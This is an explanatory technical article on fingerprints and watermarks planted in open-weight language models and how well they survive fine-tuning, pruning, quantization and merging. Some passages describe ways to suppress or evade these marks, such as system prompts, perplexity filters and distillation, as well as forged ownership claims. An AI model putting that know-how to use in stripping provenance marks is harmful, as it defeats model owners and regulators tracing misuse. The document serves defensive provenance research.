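# Whether Signals Planted in an AI Model to Trace It Survive Fine-Tuning, Pruning and Merging

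## Background: planted signals and what happens to a released model

A planted signal is an identifying mark that a developer puts into an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and determine how the model behaves. The developer hopes to use the signal to recognise the model later, under another name or inside someone else's product. Many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and people who do so often change them. Models released this way are called open-weight or, more loosely, open-source. A changed model is a derivative of the original and may no longer contain the signal.

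Suppose a developer plants a signal in a language model with eight billion weights and publishes the model. A company downloads it, trains it further on German text, merges the result with a second model that is good at mathematics, and stores the weights at lower precision so that they fit on a cheaper machine. The company then sells access through an API, an interface through which customers send text and receive replies, without disclosing where the model came from. The developer suspects that the company's model is derived from its own. It cannot see the company's weights, but it can pay for access, send prompts and study the replies. Whether it can confirm its suspicion this way depends on which signal it planted and how each of the company's changes affected that signal.

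*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for tracing a model: protecting an asset and establishing provenance. Training is expensive (the survey cites a reported figure of over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4), and weights sometimes leak, as those of a model known as Miqu did in 2024 on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Provenance matters to a wider group of people. Someone investigating an automated fraud may want to know which model wrote the messages, and a regulator may want to trace a rebranded model back to its source. In both uses, a test can match an unrelated model or miss a real derivative. A developer about to accuse a company of breaking a licence will worry most about a false match.

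### Three kinds of signal

A fingerprint is a secret prompt paired with a fixed answer that only the marked model and its derivatives should give. To check for one, the owner needs the list of secret pairs and the ability to send queries, which is all the developer in the example has. Researchers call this a black-box check. The company's service can still interfere with the check, because commercial services usually add their own instructions to each prompt and may filter what customers send.

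A text watermark is a statistical bias in a model's word choices that is too slight for a reader to notice but that the holder of a secret key can detect in ordinary output. The owner can test a sample of text without querying the model that produced it, so a watermark can also reveal the origin of an article found on a website. Evidence accumulates with each word, so short texts provide little. Some designs require more than the key. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that with one design, GaussMark, the owner must also run the text through a copy of the model.

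The owner finds a weight mark by inspecting the suspect model's weights. This is a white-box check, which requires access to the model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). The developer in the example could check for such a mark only if the company published its derivative or a court ordered it to hand over the weights. When people post derivatives openly, the owner can check them without querying the model or generating text. Liu and colleagues also describe grey-box access, in which the verifier sees limited internal information.

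Papers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues point out that one group calls the secret-prompt method "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls it "backdoor watermarking". Liu and colleagues use "fingerprint" only for traits a model has without anyone planting them, and call every planted signal a watermark.

Weight marks and secret triggers both predate today's chatbots. In 2017 Yusuke Uchida and colleagues trained image classifiers to carry a string of bits that could be read from the weights of a chosen layer. In 2018 Yossi Adi and colleagues used a known security flaw, the backdoor, for the owner's benefit by training image classifiers to give preassigned labels to a secret set of abstract pictures. Fingerprints for language models apply the same idea, with secret prompts in place of the pictures.

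### Why the signal has to sit in the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses its weights and the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j, where zᵢ is the logit of token i. For example, three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% if they were the whole vocabulary. Separate software then picks a token at random according to these next-token probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text before the process repeats.

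Most text watermarks act at this last step. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to mark some of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, then raises the logits of those tokens before it samples. Adding 2 to the logit of the third token above would raise its probability from 9% to 42%. Over a few hundred tokens, the favoured ones appear more often than chance would explain, and anyone with the key can count them. Some large commercial services use watermarks applied at sampling, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID.

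All of this assumes that the developer runs the sampling software. A user who has downloaded the weights runs other software, which doesn't raise the logits, so the third token's probability returns to 9%. Even someone who loads the model into a standard program with no intention of removing the mark gets unmarked text, because the mark was never in the model.

Gloaguen and colleagues formally define a sampling-time watermark as a function that takes the model's next-token probabilities and a key and returns altered probabilities. For an open-weight model, the function must instead take the weights θ and the key and return new weights, so that plain sampling from the new model produces marked text. Because the mark is then in the weights, any change to them can alter it.

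European law draws a similar line between a model and the product around it. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before then, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty falls on whoever provides the system, and providers of generative models are "not directly bound" by it, according to the Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. They may still sign the providers' section of the accompanying voluntary code. By 18 November 2026 the Commission had listed 103 signatories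 to that section, including Meta and Mistral, both of which have published open-weight models.

If the company in the example sold its service in the EU, it would have to mark the replies itself, and it could apply a watermark during sampling, which it controls. Article 50(2) does not directly require the developer to plant a signal that survives fine-tuning or merging. A fingerprint or weight mark would not satisfy the article anyway, because the article concerns whether a text is artificial, and these signals help show which model another model descends from. A durable text watermark could serve both purposes. It would also save companies further down the chain some work, and the European Commission treats measures that model providers build in as a way to help those companies comply.

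### What users do to a released model

Modified models are common. In February 2025, Gloaguen and colleagues cited almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads, as evidence that people share and use edited versions of open models. In July 2026, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues put the number of publicly shared merged models alone at over 40,000 in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. The figures are seventeen months apart and count different things, so their ratio is not the share of merges. Neither figure includes unpublished derivatives, such as the one in the example.

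Gloaguen and colleagues surveyed the research literature and the models then trending on Hugging Face to find out which changes to a released model matter in practice. They identified fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging.

Fine-tuning is further training on new material. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example texts or on questions with sample answers, and its weights shift to make the tokens of each example more probable. Instruction tuning is a kind of supervised fine-tuning that turns a model that merely continues text into one that answers requests. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers use it to fit a model to human preferences or to improve its reasoning. Gloaguen and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their tests because they judged,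 in early 2025, that it was much rarer than supervised fine-tuning among open models. Neither method trains the model to keep a signal planted earlier.

Fine-tuning methods differ in how many weights they change, whatever the training data. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition. In a layer whose weights form a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change all 16.8 million entries. LoRA at rank 16 instead trains two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the frozen one. The two tables hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the layer's total. Training so few numbers lets people with modest hardware adapt large models.

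Pruning sets some weights to zero to save memory. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights, usually chosen using sample texts so that the pruned model computes nearly the same results as before. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or layers. This speeds up the model more on ordinary chips, but the model then usually needs fine-tuning to recover. A test with structured pruning therefore mixes the effects of pruning and fine-tuning, so Gloaguen and colleagues tested only unstructured pruning.

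Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Eight bits allow only 256 possible values and four bits only 16, so many slightly different weights become identical. At four bits, the eight-billion-weight model of the example shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4. Simpler methods round every model's weights to the same fixed grid. Others adjust the rounding to each model to keep its weights, or the results it computes on sample texts, close to the original.

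Merging computes one set of weights from two or more models, in the simplest case as a weighted average. The merge weight α is the marked model's share, from 0 to 1; at α = 0.5 the marked model and its partner count equally. (Some papers report the partner's share t instead, so α = 1 − t.) Merging needs no training or data. The models must share an architecture, and in practice they nearly always come from one family. Scharff and colleagues describe two common motives. One is to combine skills, for example by merging a copy of a model fine-tuned on German with another copy fine-tuned on mathematics. The other is to recover abilities that fine-tuning may have damaged, a problem called catastrophic forgetting; mixing the fine-tuned model with its parent restores some of them. People also merge models that are themselves merges, as the makers of the Bulgarian model BgGPT did in repeated rounds.

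The effect of a merge on the signal depends a great deal on the other model. If the mathematics model in the example was also built from the developer's release, both models have carried the mark at some point; otherwise, the company has merged a marked model with an unmarked one. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the second case, using the original unmarked model as the partner, and acknowledge that this is harsher than most real merges.

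These users may not have considered the signal at all. Liu and colleagues distinguish such ordinary adaptation from adversarial changes, in which someone tries to remove, forge or evade a signal, for instance by training the model against it. Both can involve the same operation, but a deliberate remover can choose the method and its strength with the signal in mind. So if routine fine-tuning erases a signal, a determined remover can erase it too, but a signal that survives routine fine-tuning may still be removed by an attack designed for it.

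### Requirements and measures

A useful signal must be detectable in the marked model without harming its performance, absent from unrelated models, and durable. Durability becomes a requirement when a model's weights are released. Gloaguen and colleagues define it as how well detection survives changes to the model's parameters. They distinguish it from robustness, which is how well detection survives edits to the text, such as paraphrasing or deleting words. A text watermark can survive heavy paraphrasing and still disappear when the model is merged with another. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the text watermarks available in early 2025 and found none that survived all the common changes to a model.

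Resistance to spoofing matters much less for open-weight models than for closed services. A company that watermarks the output of its own service must guard against outsiders producing harmful text that bears its mark. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the model and get marked text, including harmful text. A positive test is therefore evidence that the text came from the model or a derivative, but it doesn't identify who ran it.

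Fingerprints are usually measured by the fingerprint success rate, which some researchers call the verification success rate. This is the share of secret prompts that return the planted answer. Some researchers instead send a single prompt many times and report the share of sampled replies that contain the answer. One success in ten can be meaningful evidence if the answer is a string that no other model would plausibly produce, but if it is an everyday word, even a high rate needs checking against unrelated models.

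A text watermark detector returns a score, and unmarked text sometimes scores high by chance, so researchers set a threshold for flagging text as marked. They choose one that wrongly flags a fixed share of unmarked texts, usually 1% or 5%, and then report the share of marked texts it flags. This second share is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. It means little without the false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold raises both. Scharff and colleagues use a false-positive rate of 1%.

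A low detection rate per text can still be enough to trace a model. Suppose a detector flags 1% of unmarked texts and 20% of a derivative's texts. It is a poor test of a single essay, because it misses four marked texts in five. But a developer who collects 500 replies from a suspect service should expect about 5 flags if the model is unrelated and about 100 if it is the derivative, a gap too large to be due to chance. This assumes that the replies are independent and that the detector really flags only 1% of unmarked text of the same kind. If both assumptions hold, a weakened watermark may fail to label individual texts, which is what the European rules are about, but still let the developer identify the derivative.

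Harm to the model is harder to capture in one number. The most common measure is perplexity, which reflects how hard a text is for a second, reference model to predict. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reference model gave each token. A text would have a perplexity of 6 if the reference model gave every token a probability of one in six. Lower values usually go with more fluent text, but a model stuck in a loop also scores low, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Scharff and colleagues therefore also count how often runs of three tokens recur, and run the marked models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

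## Secret prompts with fixed answers

To plant a fingerprint, a developer chooses a secret prompt x and an answer y, then fine-tunes the model before release until it answers x with y. Later, the developer sends x to the suspect service and compares the reply with y.

The training minimises a cross-entropy loss. For one pair, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, write it as

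ℓ(θ, x, y) = −log p_θ(y | x),

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ answers x with y. With several pairs, the developer minimises the sum of their losses. If the original model gives y a probability of one in 100,000, the loss is about 11.5. By the time training has raised the probability to 90%, the loss is about 0.1.

The training loss covers only the answer, not the prompt. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Jiashu Xu, Fei Wang and colleagues (2024) also tried training a model to predict the whole text, including the secret prompt. Their prompts were random strings, so the model had to learn noise, and both its general performance and the fingerprint's durability declined.

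Training on nothing but strange pairs can damage a model, so developers also include something that holds its ordinary behaviour in place. Jiashu Xu and colleagues add five ordinary instructions with normal answers for every secret pair. Ten pairs then make a training set of only 60 examples, and planting them in a model with 13 billion weights took under a minute on one GPU. Nasery and colleagues mix in text that the original model generated, and after each training step they also pull the weights back towards their original values:

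new weights = (1 − λ) × trained weights + λ × original weights.

They set λ to 0.75. A weight that has moved 0.04 from its original value therefore ends the step only 0.01 away.

### Prompts that nobody else would type

An owner can avoid accidental matches by choosing prompts that no customer would send. Jiashu Xu and colleagues drew random strings from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and the model's own vocabulary, and appended the word "FINGERPRINT" as an instruction. The answer to all ten prompts was the Japanese word for hedgehog.

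Earlier backdoors for language models used much shorter triggers, such as the letters "cf". In the team's tests, generative models learned these less reliably and lost them more easily. The wording around the secret string mattered too. With the bare instruction, the training loss started above 3. When the researchers placed the string inside a dialogue in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message, the loss started at about 1, so the model had less to learn. This version also did less harm to the model and lasted longer.

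Jiashu Xu and colleagues also tested whether other prompts triggered the secret answer, "hedgehog", in twelve fine-tuned derivatives. Ordinary prompts never did, and new random strings of the same kind as the secret prompts did less than 1% of the time in ten of the derivatives. In the other two, the random strings triggered it 20% and 36% of the time. Those two models had apparently learned to give that answer to odd strings in general, which makes the fingerprint easier for an outsider to discover.

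A variant of the method trains only the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and a small add-on that the owner keeps private. To check for the fingerprint, the owner combines the add-on with the suspect model's embeddings. This requires access to the suspect model's weights, which the developer in the running example does not have.

### Binding the answers to the prompts

A list of ten prompts and answers convinces its owner, but an outsider cannot tell when the owner wrote it. A person could query someone else's model, record a few of its replies and later present them as fingerprints. Jiashu Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose that publishers register their secrets with a trusted third party, though they concede that setting one up may be harder than the verification itself.

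Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, instead take the choice of answer away from the owner. They use a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed length that looks random. The same text always gives the same number, but changing a single letter changes the number unpredictably. The owner writes a set Q of k questions and a list R of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For each question qᵢ it computes

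Hᵢ = Hash(qᵢ ∥ Q ∥ R) and j = Hᵢ mod 256,

where ∥ means joining texts end to end. The remainder j is the last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, and it picks the answer from the list.

Suppose the owner writes three questions whose hashes end in the bytes a7, 2c and f1. In decimal these are 167, 44 and 241, so the owner must train the model to give those answers. Each hash covers the whole set of questions, so changing one word of the third question changes all three hashes. They might then end in 5e, b0 and 13, and the answers would have to be 94, 176 and 19.

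A false claimant has not trained the model, so they have to find questions to which it already gives the assigned answers. If each reply matches with probability 1/256, the replies to three questions all match about once in 16.8 million attempts, and the replies to ten questions about once in 10²⁴.

Russinovich and colleagues propose a more lenient test, because fine-tuning may erase some of the answers. The test accepts a claim if at least two of ten replies match. They measured the chance that an unmarked model gives a particular assigned answer at less than one in 1,000. At a rate of one in 1,000, an honest owner would wrongly accuse an unrelated model about once in 22,000 tests.

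Two matches are much weaker evidence if the claimant may be dishonest. They could pick ten questions that the model already answers with phrases from the list, then keep making trivial edits to one of them. Each edit changes all ten assigned answers at random. With a 1/256 chance of a match per question, about one edit in 1,500 gives two or more matches, and a computer can try that many in well under a second. An outsider judging a claim should ask for more matches, or for proof that the claimant fixed the questions before the model's release.

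Dates also matter when several people have planted fingerprints in the same line of models. Suppose a developer publishes a fingerprinted model, one company fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, and a second company fine-tunes the result. The final model may carry both fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues would determine which came first by testing the earlier versions. The developer can show its fingerprint in the first company's model, but that company cannot show its own in the developer's original.

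### Training for the service around the model

A system prompt, the instructions that a commercial service adds to its customers' messages, can hide a fingerprint without changing the model's weights. Russinovich and colleagues tried seven system prompts, including instructions to talk like a pirate, to start every reply with "ANSWER:" and to discuss only the weather. The pirate and weather instructions suppressed the fingerprints in every model tested when the fingerprints had been trained without system prompts. With the fingerprint of Jiashu Xu and colleagues, a request for courtesy cut the probability of the fixed answer to under 4%.

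Russinovich and colleagues had GPT-4 write a varied set of system prompts, and trained the model to give each secret question the same answer under all of them. For a model not yet trained to hold conversations, they wrapped the questions in the chat formats of several model families, since a later user may train it on any of these. They also added two to five random tokens before and after each question, so that the answer depends on the question and not on the text around it. They found that this padding helps the fingerprint survive later fine-tuning.

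Alongside the secret pairs, the model trains on ordinary questions, including rephrased ones on the same topics as the secret questions. For these ordinary questions, a second term in the loss penalises any drift from the original model's next-token probabilities. After training, the model still gave the fixed answers to secret questions made of random tokens with over 99% probability under every system prompt. For secret questions in plain English, the average probability was 83%.

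### Rare prompts and natural ones

Random strings do better in that test, and they usually survive fine-tuning better too. Nasery and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to text like its training examples, which rarely resemble random strings. A plain English question shares words and phrasing with the training examples, so an update meant for other questions can also change its answer. But after one round of medical fine-tuning, Russinovich and colleagues needed fewer queries to confirm natural questions than random ones.

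But rare prompts are easy to notice. A company that wants to avoid detection, or just to block nonsense, can compute the perplexity of every incoming prompt and refuse those that score too high. *EverTracer* (Zhenhua Xu, Meng Han and Wenpeng Xing, 2025) measured how far secret prompts stand out from the ordinary instructions in two collections, Alpaca and Dolly, using GPT-2 and the newer, larger Llama 3 8B Instruct as reference models.

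| Prompts | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Perplexity under Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 124 | 48 |
| Dolly (ordinary) | 173 | 166 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 245 | 1,048 |
| Chain & Hash, natural questions | 168 | 86 |

A filter based on the newer model would easily separate the random strings from customers' questions, but the natural questions fall within the ordinary range. On a general-purpose service, such a filter would also risk blocking the web addresses, code and encoded data that customers paste in. Russinovich and colleagues therefore recommend random strings for general-purpose models and natural questions for specialised models, whose operators can more easily reject unusual input.

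### Unlikely but plausible answers

Nasery and colleagues keep the natural prompts of some earlier designs but replace the random answers. In one earlier pair, a sentence about proteins is followed by a remark about the architect Le Corbusier. Training has to change the model a great deal to make such an improbable answer the most likely one. These changes add up as fingerprints are added, and earlier work had planted no more than about 100 in one model.

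An owner may need far more fingerprints than that. Using a fingerprint as evidence can reveal its prompt, which other companies can then block, so Nasery and colleagues assume each fingerprint works only once. An owner may also want to give each licensed customer a copy with a different selection of fingerprints, to find out whose copy leaked.

Perinucleus sampling picks answers that are unlikely but still plausible according to the probabilities of the model being marked. Each prompt is a sentence generated by a language model and beginning with a common English word. Given this prompt, the model being marked computes the probability of every possible next token. The method sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities in that order until the total reaches a threshold t. The tokens counted so far form the "nucleus", and the answer is chosen at random from the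 next k tokens.

Nasery and colleagues use t = 0.8 and k = 3. Suppose the most probable tokens have probabilities of 45%, 25%, 12%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The first three form the nucleus because they add up to 82%, which is above the 80% threshold, and the answer is one of the next three. The chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% before training. For a longer answer, the model continues from the chosen token as usual. The researchers planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B this way with little loss of quality.

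A plausible answer is weaker evidence, because an unrelated model might give it too. Nasery and colleagues bound this risk by assuming that an unrelated model gives the right answer with a probability of at most 1/k, as if it were guessing among the k candidates. If the owner tests M fingerprints and claims the model once m of them match, the probability of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²),

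provided that m is larger than M/k. With k = 3, six matches out of ten leave a bound of 24%, which would persuade nobody. Sixty out of a hundred bring it below one in a million, although the share of matches is the same. The bound is pessimistic, since an unrelated model would more often choose a token from the nucleus. Still, an owner who relies on plausible answers should count on many fingerprints and not a handful.

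Natural wording does not protect a fingerprint from system prompts. When Russinovich and colleagues planted Perinucleus fingerprints in Llama 3 8B Instruct, all worked under a standard system prompt, but fewer than 10% worked when the system prompt gave instructions about style. Training in the model's chat format raised that share to about 90%, but the model then no longer followed system prompts reliably in ordinary conversations, which a paying customer would notice.

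### Copying a fingerprint to sibling models

A developer often builds several models from one base, such as a chat model and a mathematics model. Marking the base does nothing for siblings that already exist, and marking each sibling separately multiplies the work. Zhenhua Xu, Qichen Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, plant the fingerprint once, in a copy of the base, and subtract the original weights from the marked ones:

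τ = θ_marked − θ_base.

They then add this difference to a sibling with weights θ′, which gives θ′ + λτ, where λ sets the strength and is normally 1. If planting the fingerprint moved one weight from 0.120 to 0.123, then with λ = 1 the same weight in a sibling would go from 0.150 to 0.153. The sibling needs no training, but it must have the same architecture and descend from the same base, since otherwise the weight in a given position may have a different function. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, credits this work as the first to formalise the idea.

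The team copied two kinds of rare-prompt fingerprint to eight derivatives of Llama 2. One kind, built from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data, produced its fixed answer to every prompt in all eight. The other, from Instructional Fingerprinting, produced its answer to 87.5% of prompts in the base model and 62.5% to 100% in the derivatives. Both kinds transferred perfectly in the five other model families tested. Lower values of λ weakened the fingerprint.

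Zhenhua Xu, Zhaokun Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, train the fingerprint into a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on a base model, then apply the same adapter to a model derived from that base. With an adapter trained on Llama 2 7B, the derived mathematics model WizardMath gave the fixed answer to every secret prompt. Transferring an adapter takes much less computing power than full fine-tuning, but in the team's comparison full fine-tuning produced the more durable fingerprint. Neither method can add a fingerprint to a copy that someone has already downloaded.

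### Memorised text in place of a prompt and answer

EverTracer doesn't use a fixed answer, so it is a fingerprint only in a looser sense. The owner trains the model on ordinary text and later tests whether a suspect model has memorised it. The test comes from membership inference, a set of techniques privacy researchers use to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

In the experiments, the owner's secret was a set of 100 news texts. The researchers fine-tuned the model on them with LoRA, and fine-tuned a separate reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same source. To check a suspect, they made ten altered versions of each secret text by replacing 30% of its tokens with words of similar meaning. A model that has memorised a text gives its exact wording a much higher probability than the altered versions. With the altered versions in K pairs, xₖ⁺ and xₖ⁻,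 the size of this gap is

V(x) = log p(x) − (1/2K) Σₖ [log p(xₖ⁺) + log p(xₖ⁻)].

(The paper subtracts in the opposite order; in the order used here, a larger V suggests memorisation.) Some texts have a high V in any model because they consist of stock phrases. The researchers therefore subtract the reference model's V from the suspect's. If V for one text is 35 in the suspect model and 12 in the reference model, the difference of 23 suggests that the suspect was trained on the text. An unrelated model might have a V of 13, a difference of only 1.

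The researchers set the threshold so that at most 5% of unseen texts from the same source pass, and report the share of secret texts that do. This share, which they call a fingerprint success rate, is a detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. An unrelated model should therefore score about 5%, compared with close to zero on an exact-answer fingerprint. Freshly marked models scored between 97% and 100%. The secret texts are also hard to filter out. Their average perplexity was 83 or lower under both reference models in the table above, below that of the ordinary Dolly instructions.

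However, the owner can run this test only if the service reports the probability of each token in a text that the owner supplies. The developer in the running example receives only written answers, so could not run it. The procedure also does not require the owner to commit to its texts in advance. A false claimant could therefore search for passages that someone else's model has memorised and present those as the secret, so an honest owner would have to register its texts before releasing the model.

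## Text watermarks built into the weights

A service can hide a fingerprint by blocking or altering the secret prompt that reveals it. A text watermark is harder to block, because the developer can look for it in replies to everyday questions.

### Red and green tokens

The best-known text watermark is the sampling-time design described earlier, which raises the logits of favoured tokens, and most designs for open weights borrow from it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design, and later papers call it KGW after the initials of the paper's first three authors. Before each token, the sampling software hashes the previous token together with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens, which holds a share γ of the vocabulary, and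 a red list, which holds the rest. The software then adds a fixed boost δ to the logits of the green tokens. The split looks random, but the same key and previous token always produce the same split, so anyone with the key can reconstruct it.

If γ is 0.25, δ is 2, and the model gives many tokens about the same probability, the boost raises the green share of chosen tokens from 25% to 0.25e² / (0.25e² + 0.75), or about 71%. But if one token has a probability of 99% and is red, the boost lowers that probability only to 93%, even if every alternative is green. The watermark therefore rarely changes near-certain words, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and most of the evidence comes from places where the model has real alternatives. A stricter version in the same paper banned red tokens, which made some common phrases impossible to write.

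The detector reconstructs the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

T is the number of tokens tested and G is the number that are green. About γT tokens would be green by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. In one of the paper's examples, T is 36 and γ is 0.25, so about 9 tokens should be green by chance, but 28 are. The denominator is about 2.6, so z is about 7.3. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in a trillion attempts.

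A threshold of z = 4 gives a false-positive rate of 0.003%. At that threshold, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token texts from a small model, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, typically passages the model had memorised and repeated almost word for word.

Whether a student or another company's model wrote a text, about a share γ of its tokens should be green, because neither writes with the key. Repetition can skew this share. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a text that repeats the name twenty times gains twenty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated pair of tokens only once. The test takes little compute because it needs the key and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) but not the model.

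### Training a model to imitate the watermark

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) moves KGW into the weights by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The teacher is the original model running with the watermarking software. The student starts as a copy of the original and trains until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's boosted ones. The developer then publishes the student in place of the original.

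The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ).

It is zero when the two sets are identical. The loss adds it up over every position t in a text and averages the totals over N training texts:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₜ KL( p_marked(· | x_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ).

Here x_<t stands for the tokens before position t, p_marked for the teacher's probabilities after the boost, and p_θ for the student's probabilities. In the three-token example from the background section, the original probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the third token is green and δ is 2, the teacher's probabilities become 42%, 16% and 42%. Before training, the student's probabilities are still the original ones, so the loss at this position starts at about 0.39. It falls as training raises the student's probability for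 the third token in this context.

The student never receives the key, so it has to learn from examples which tokens the teacher boosts after each previous token. The examples can be ordinary web text, because the loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's and does not depend on which word actually comes next. Gu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 5,000 steps on batches of 64 passages, each 512 tokens long, or about 164 million tokens.

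How well this works depends on how much the student has to memorise. KGW can hash any number k of previous tokens. With k = 0, every position uses the same green list. With k = 1, there is a list for each possible previous token, or 32,000 lists for Llama 2, and with k = 2 there are about a billion. Gu and colleagues measured the p-value of 200-token texts, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, and reported the median.

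| Previous tokens hashed (k) | Watermark applied at sampling | Watermark distilled into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |

These figures are for δ = 2. At k = 2 the student learned almost nothing useful, though training it five times as long lowered the median to 0.012. Weaker boosts are also harder to learn. At k = 1, halving δ raised the student's median to 0.007.

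Gu and colleagues also distilled a watermark called KTH, which uses random scores instead of a green list. Its key assigns every token a score r between 0 and 1 at each position, and the software picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. A token with p = 0.6 and r = 0.5 gets 0.31, and one with p = 0.3 and r = 0.9 gets 0.70, so the software picks the second. The detector checks whether the text lines up with the sequence of scores. The student learned KTH well when every text began at the same point in the sequence, but with 256 possible starting points the median p-value for its text was 0.08.

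People who run an open model choose their own sampling settings, which can affect a watermark. The most common is temperature, which divides the logits before the software turns them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the model choose the most likely tokens more often. With the distilled KGW mark at k = 1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 improved the median p-value from 7 × 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹².

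In a second version of distillation, the teacher writes marked texts and the student trains on them as on any other text. Gu and colleagues generated 640,000 such texts. This method needs only the teacher's output, so an outsider can use it to copy a closed service's watermark. To test this, the team trained Alpaca-7B on marked replies from Llama 2-Chat 7B, which refuses harmful requests. Alpaca complied with most harmful requests, and its harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002 when tested for Llama 2-Chat's watermark.

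This weakens a text watermark as evidence of descent. If the replies from the company's model carry the developer's watermark, the company may have built its model from the developer's weights, or it may have trained an unrelated model on text that the developer's model wrote. A licence might treat these cases very differently. A fingerprint is less likely to spread this way, because ordinary replies do not contain the secret answers.

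### Random noise in the weights

A developer can embed a watermark without training by adding random numbers to some of the weights and keeping those numbers as the key. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) does this in the output layer. Later papers call the scheme Unremovable, after a property the paper proves under certain assumptions.

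The output layer computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of internal values plus a constant, the bias. The developer draws a number Δᵢ for each token i from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. A Δ of 0.5 multiplies the token's term in the probability formula by 1.65, and a Δ of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.61. The result resembles KGW with a single fixed list, except that each token has its own boost or penalty.

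To test a text, the owner adds up the Δ of every distinct token in it. Dividing by the standard deviation of that sum gives a score on the same scale as KGW's z:

Z = Σ_{i∈S} Δᵢ / (ε√|S|),

where S is the set of distinct tokens and |S| is how many there are. If someone wrote the text without the key, the sum is just an addition of independent random numbers, and Z follows the standard normal distribution. Suppose that ε is 0.5 and the text has 100 distinct tokens. For unmarked text the sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5. In marked text, tokens with a high Δ are more common. If the model chose freely among many tokens, the average Δ of the chosen ones would be about ε², or 0.25, giving a sum of 25 and a Z of 5. Real texts score lower because grammar and subject matter dictate many of the words.

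Christ and colleagues' detector uses the size of each Δ, and it caught far more marked texts than a version that only counts tokens with a positive Δ, as KGW's detector would. With ε at 0.5 or more, the full detector caught at least 80% of responses of up to 300 tokens from a model with 1.3 billion weights, at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%.

Gloaguen and colleagues point out a practical flaw in the scheme. No prominent open model has biases in its output layer, so the developer has to add them, and a user who switches them off gets the original model back. A user could also accidentally lose them by loading the weights into software written for models without them.

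*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) avoids this problem by adding the noise to weights the model already has. It adds a separate random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each entry of a single matrix in one of the model's middle or later layers. The list of these numbers, ξ, is the key.

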